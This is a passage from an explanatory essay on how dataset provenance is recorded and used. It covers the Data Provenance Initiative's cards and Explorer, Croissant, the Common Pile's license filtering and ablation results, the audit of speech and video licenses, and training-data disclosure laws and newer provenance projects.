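Hosting sites already combine readable text with structured data. In *Create a dataset card*, Hugging Face tells uploaders to describe their dataset in a README file and put machine-readable tags at the top, an idea it credits to model cards. The tags help users search the site, but uploaders choose them, and they can be uninformative for repackaged data. For example, the Data Provenance Initiative uploaded a collection of datasets from SEACrowd, a catalog of Southeast Asian language data, and one version of the collection's README gives the language as English and the license as unknown. A data provenance card for the same collection would have separate language and license entries for each dataset.

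Croissant, a metadata format that MLCommons released in 2024, is more ambitious. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant file describes how a dataset's files and fields fit together, so that different programs can load the data without custom code. Hugging Face generates these files automatically for many of its datasets, and in 2025 the machine learning conference NeurIPS began requiring them for new datasets submitted to its datasets track.

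Croissant is much better than the Initiative's cards at helping software read the data itself, and it doesn't depend on one group of volunteers to write every entry. But using the format doesn't make the information correct. A file can have a correctly formatted license field that names the wrong license, and the Initiative's manual license checks help catch such errors. The two approaches are compatible, and a future card could link to a Croissant file for each dataset.

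Neither format fully records how people changed the data between versions. *ProvCards* (2026), which concerns scientific workflows, proposes separate cards for datasets and for the steps that change them. In its example, one script handles missing values and another handles outliers, turning a raw dataset into an intermediate one and then a final one. The three datasets, the two scripts and a settings file each get a card. Links between the cards record the order of events, and a "ProvDeck" groups a project's cards.

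For fine-tuning data, cards like these could show who rewrote a dataset's questions, who uploaded the result and at which step a share-alike condition disappeared. A data provenance card would list the dataset's sources and licenses but not this sequence of changes. Showing the sequence would require people or their software to record each step as it happened. The Initiative was working with datasets already in circulation, so its annotators could only reconstruct the datasets' histories from papers, repositories and license pages.

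## How developers have used the tools

The Initiative built its tools for model builders, dataset creators and researchers. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* mentions policymakers as well as researchers, and VentureBeat (2023) also mentioned journalists when the tools came out.

Web searches turned up only one well-documented case of developers using the tools. Model builders, some of whom belonged to the Initiative, used the Initiative's labels to help choose training data. It is unclear how many people have downloaded the Initiative's data releases or published a data provenance card alongside a model. Citations of the audit don't show whether people used the Explorer, since someone can quote the audit's figures on missing licenses without opening the tool.

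### The Common Pile

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers could train a good language model on only public domain and openly licensed text. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, such as patents, court decisions and research papers. One source, the Data Provenance Initiative, supplied datasets with examples of tasks like question answering and summarization. The Initiative had audited these datasets as fine-tuning data, but Kandpal and colleagues used them in pretraining so that the model would be trained on the question-and-answer format early.

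They wanted to avoid what they call license laundering, in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a license without having the right to grant it. A license filter can't detect this, so they also used the Initiative's tooling to check other properties. They kept only datasets that contained English or code, had no model-generated text, were openly licensed according to the audit, and took their original text only from "recognized public domain sources". They seem to have used that phrase loosely, because many of the datasets they kept draw on Wikipedia, which is under a share-alike license.

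*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) names the Data Provenance Explorer as a tool for this kind of filtering. The paper draws on the Common Pile, which was still in preparation at the time, so this is almost certainly the same case and not a second adopter.

In an appendix, Kandpal and colleagues list about 300 datasets with their collections and licenses, and usually a citation. The list serves much the same purpose as a data provenance card, which they did not publish. About a third of the datasets are parts of CommitPackFT, a collection of code changes, each covering one programming language.

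The list also shows where the labels or the filtering went wrong. Anthropic HH is not listed as its own collection, presumably because the filter caught its model-written replies, but a repackaged copy from another collection, DialogStudio, got through. So did TweetSumm, which is built from customer-service conversations on Twitter, which is not a public domain source. StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, appears twice, once under a share-alike license and once under the MIT License. Both are open licenses, so the discrepancy did no harm here, but it would matter to a company that avoids share-alike data.

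The collections overlapped heavily. The Initiative's portion shrank from 9.7 million documents to 3.5 million. Kandpal and colleagues list no language, length or quality filter for this source, so most of the loss must come from their removal of near-duplicates, which are documents that share more than 90% of their 20-word sequences. SQuAD alone is in at least five of the listed datasets. Adding up the sizes on a set of provenance cards would have overestimated the amount of this data by a factor of nearly three.

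The remaining data came to 3.4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the filtered Common Pile. The developers repeated it six times, which raised its share to 0.5% of the trillion tokens they used to train Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model. It made up 4.5% of the text in a short final phase on high-quality data. On average, Comma did about as well as Meta's first Llama model of the same size, which had a similar training budget but used unlicensed text.

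The Initiative's data contributed little to that result. Kandpal and colleagues trained two smaller models, one with this data and one without it, but otherwise identical. The average benchmark score was 40.8 with the data and 40.0 without it. The researchers describe the drop on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, as the only notable one (39.9 to 37.6). The score on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of the physical world, fell almost as far, from 65.8 to 63.8. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference may be noise.

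Knowing exactly which datasets were in the mixture also let the researchers drop the Winogrande benchmark from this comparison, because it was among those they had taken from the Initiative. Those datasets also included CoS-E, a set of human explanations for answers to CommonsenseQA questions, so the CommonsenseQA test was not entirely unseen, although the researchers describe all the remaining tests as unseen. The overlap does not seem to have inflated the CommonsenseQA score, which was about a point higher for the model trained without the Initiative's data.

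The case shows that the labels are good enough for a serious project and save a team from auditing hundreds of datasets itself. It provides little evidence of demand from people unconnected to the Initiative, because Longpre is one of the paper's authors, and two others, Enrico Shippole and Stella Biderman, had coauthored the Initiative's later audit of text, speech and video. The release also does not seem to have drawn many people to this portion of the data. The Common Pile page on Hugging Face appears to show 61 recent downloads for it, against 36,200 for the court decisions, although people who want the whole corpus may be getting it in another form.

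### What people outside the audit have said

Biderman, executive director of the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, discussed the audit with MIT News in August 2024. She had no part in it, but she had coauthored the Initiative's paper on website restrictions that July. She said many policy proposals assume people can correctly identify the licenses on data. In her view, the audit showed that they can't and then significantly improved the available information. She also praised its legal discussion as valuable to people without a large company's legal team, many of whom were "quietly struggling to figure out how to handle data licensing".

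Her praise is informed, because she had the problem herself, and her later involvement in the Common Pile suggests she meant it. But she was assessing the paper, and she did not say she had tested the Explorer or checked a sample of its labels.

*Do Not Trust Licenses You See* is more skeptical of the approach. It argues that people cannot trace a dataset's legal obligations from end to end by hand, and proposes that AI systems do it instead. But Kandpal and colleagues, who developed the Common Pile, say they have not found a reliable automatic way to identify licensed text and often resort to manual review. Many websites display a Creative Commons license as an image, which text-based software misses. Other people write contradictory notices, such as "All rights reserved / CC-BY", or invent their own terms.

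Both positions are plausible because they concern different parts of the work. Software can follow thousands of links between datasets, which no volunteer has time to do, but someone still has to decide what "MIT-ish terms" means. Current AI models are far more capable than those of early 2025, so software may now be able to do more of the work than when the two papers came out.

### Keeping the records current

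The Explorer's download and citation counts date from September 2023, so they show what was popular then more than what other developers use now. Its license information can also go out of date, because copyright owners can change their licenses. Meta shut down Papers with Code in July 2025, so nobody can now repeat the original comparison of aggregators' license labels in full.

Developers also continue to publish datasets without licenses. *65% of 4,893 Indic-language datasets declare no license*, a 2026 post on Hugging Face's forum, reports a scan of the site on August 1 of that year for datasets in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other languages of the region. The datasets without a license tag accounted for 46% of the downloads. The share without a tag is close to the 69% that the Initiative's auditors found on Hugging Face in 2023, though the samples differ and an untagged dataset may still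 have a license in its paper or repository.

The Initiative kept adding records after the launch. The Common Pile's list includes HelpSteer and the Aya Dataset, whose papers appeared in November 2023 and February 2024. By the end of 2024, the audit of text had grown from 44 collections to 108, and from 1,858 datasets to 3,717. The team chose the additions by going through Hugging Face's most downloaded language datasets each month from April to July 2024.

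It is doubtful that the Explorer has kept up with the Initiative's audits. The MIT Media Lab's page still describes it as covering "1800+" text datasets, about half the number the Initiative had audited by then. The page may be out of date, and it does not show when the tool was last updated. A cautious developer would treat the Explorer as a snapshot and check recent datasets separately.

Updating the Data Provenance Explorer properly would take a lot of work because volunteers trace each dataset's history by hand, which Longpre and colleagues call onerous. A Mozilla infrastructure fund supports the Data Provenance Initiative.

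### Websites, speech and video

The Web Data Explorer, one of two extensions of the Initiative's work, shows trends in websites' stated preferences about the use of their content for AI. The Initiative found that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023, and that a site's terms of service often don't match its robots.txt file. The tool serves a different purpose from the original Explorer. Developers can use it to learn that a news site now objects to crawling, but not whether a particular dataset contains text from that site or whether the dataset's creators collected the text before the objection.

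The second extension is the December 2024 audit of text, speech and video. Kabbara is the last of its 43 authors, a position that often, but not always, goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work. The audit covers 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. For speech, the team focused on automatic speech recognition data. For video, it chose datasets that were published, highly cited or downloaded at least 100 times on Hugging Face.

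The most important change was in what the annotators recorded. In addition to each dataset's license, they looked up the terms attached to its sources. These might be a website's terms of service, or the conditions that a company such as OpenAI places on its models' output. Longpre and colleagues then compared the two, measuring text in tokens and the other media in hours:

| | Text | Speech | Video |
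|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets audited | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Content under a non-commercial license | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Content with a non-commercial restriction on a source | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Content with a restricted source, but a permissive license or none | 79% | 55% | 65% |

A company that filters the text by license would remove the 21% of tokens marked non-commercial. Practically all of the remaining tokens come from datasets with at least one restricted source, so filtering by source as well would leave almost nothing. With speech, about a quarter of what passes the license filter would remain, because it has no known source restriction.

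The 99.8% figure for text probably overstates the share of tokens that came from restricted sources. A dataset apparently counts in full if any one of its sources is restricted, so a large dataset that mixes Wikipedia articles with a little ChatGPT output would add all its tokens to the restricted total. Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, supply more than a trillion of the 2.1 trillion text tokens, and Wikipedia allows commercial use.

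It is also uncertain how much these restrictions bind anyone, and the paper doesn't settle the question. For text, many of them come from the disputed terms on model output. For speech and video, the main source is YouTube, which supplies about 70% of the hours and forbids outsiders to crawl it even when a video's creator has chosen a permissive license. The Common Pile's developers nonetheless transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos that their creators had released under CC BY, and treated the transcripts as openly licensed. Longpre is an author of both papers. The Common Pile's approach suits developers who care mainly about the copyright holder's permission, but not those who worry about breaching a platform's contract.

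The audit also contains the best argument for labeling every dataset separately, which is the Explorer's most laborious feature. If a whole collection takes on the license of its strictest dataset, 96% of the text tokens become non-commercial, compared with 21% when each dataset is judged separately. Most collections don't publish the information needed to do this, so a careful company without it would discard a lot of data that the licenses would have let it use.

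### Disclosure laws and newer provenance projects

Developers now have legal reasons to keep records of this kind. California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers twelve categories, including how they acquired and cleaned the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether any of it is synthetic. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, and the European Commission began enforcing its rules in August 2026.

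The first results have been poor, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). In its statement under the California law, OpenAI says it trains on public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers. A novelist could not learn from this whether her books were included. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to be vague, much as Longpre, Kabbara and their coauthors warned in 2024. The AI company xAI has challenged the California law in court, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

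Orr mainly argues that more detail would not be enough. People can learn from a list of contents what went into a dataset, but little about why, so they have little basis for contesting the choice. For instance, companies don't explain how their web crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first, although these decisions can favor older, well-linked, English-language institutions. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look tidy and inevitable.

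A data provenance card would clearly improve on OpenAI's statement, because it names each dataset and its sources. Orr's objection would still apply, since the card doesn't record why a developer chose those datasets or what the developer rejected. But Orr sets a high standard, and simpler disclosure still has value. A copyright holder who wants to know whether a model was trained on her work needs a list of what the training data contains before she needs the reasons for choosing it. The larger obstacle is that cards cover only public datasets that the Initiative has audited, while much of the big companies' training data is private.

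Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project, aims to let the companies supply that information themselves. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a standard format for recording a dataset's origin, licensing and chain of custody, and a registry to store these records. In a second type of record, for models, the developer lists the datasets used, with a link to each one's record and its share of the training tokens, and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or "undisclosed". This is close to the symbolic attribution that the Initiative proposed in 2023, except that the model's own developer makes the claims. Sourcelume puts the claims in a form that other people can check, but doesn't check them itself. The project has tried out its dataset records on a Danish training corpus.

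Nierbeck and Goodyear cite a 2024 audit that found license omissions above 70%, which matches the Initiative's published figure. That suggests the audit helped them make the case for their project, but it is not evidence that they used the Explorer or modeled their format on the cards.

The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which serves publishers and libraries, is working on a related problem. In October 2026 it announced a 12-month pilot to develop a minimal set of metadata for scholarly content in AI systems (NISO, 2026). The pilot focuses on what happens after training, when an AI search tool retrieves an article to answer a question and the reader never visits the publisher's site. Publishers and librarians have long used visits to judge what content is worth, so they want the tool to report what it used and credit the source. Such a record could show that a system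 retrieved a particular article to answer a question, but not whether the article was in the model's training data.
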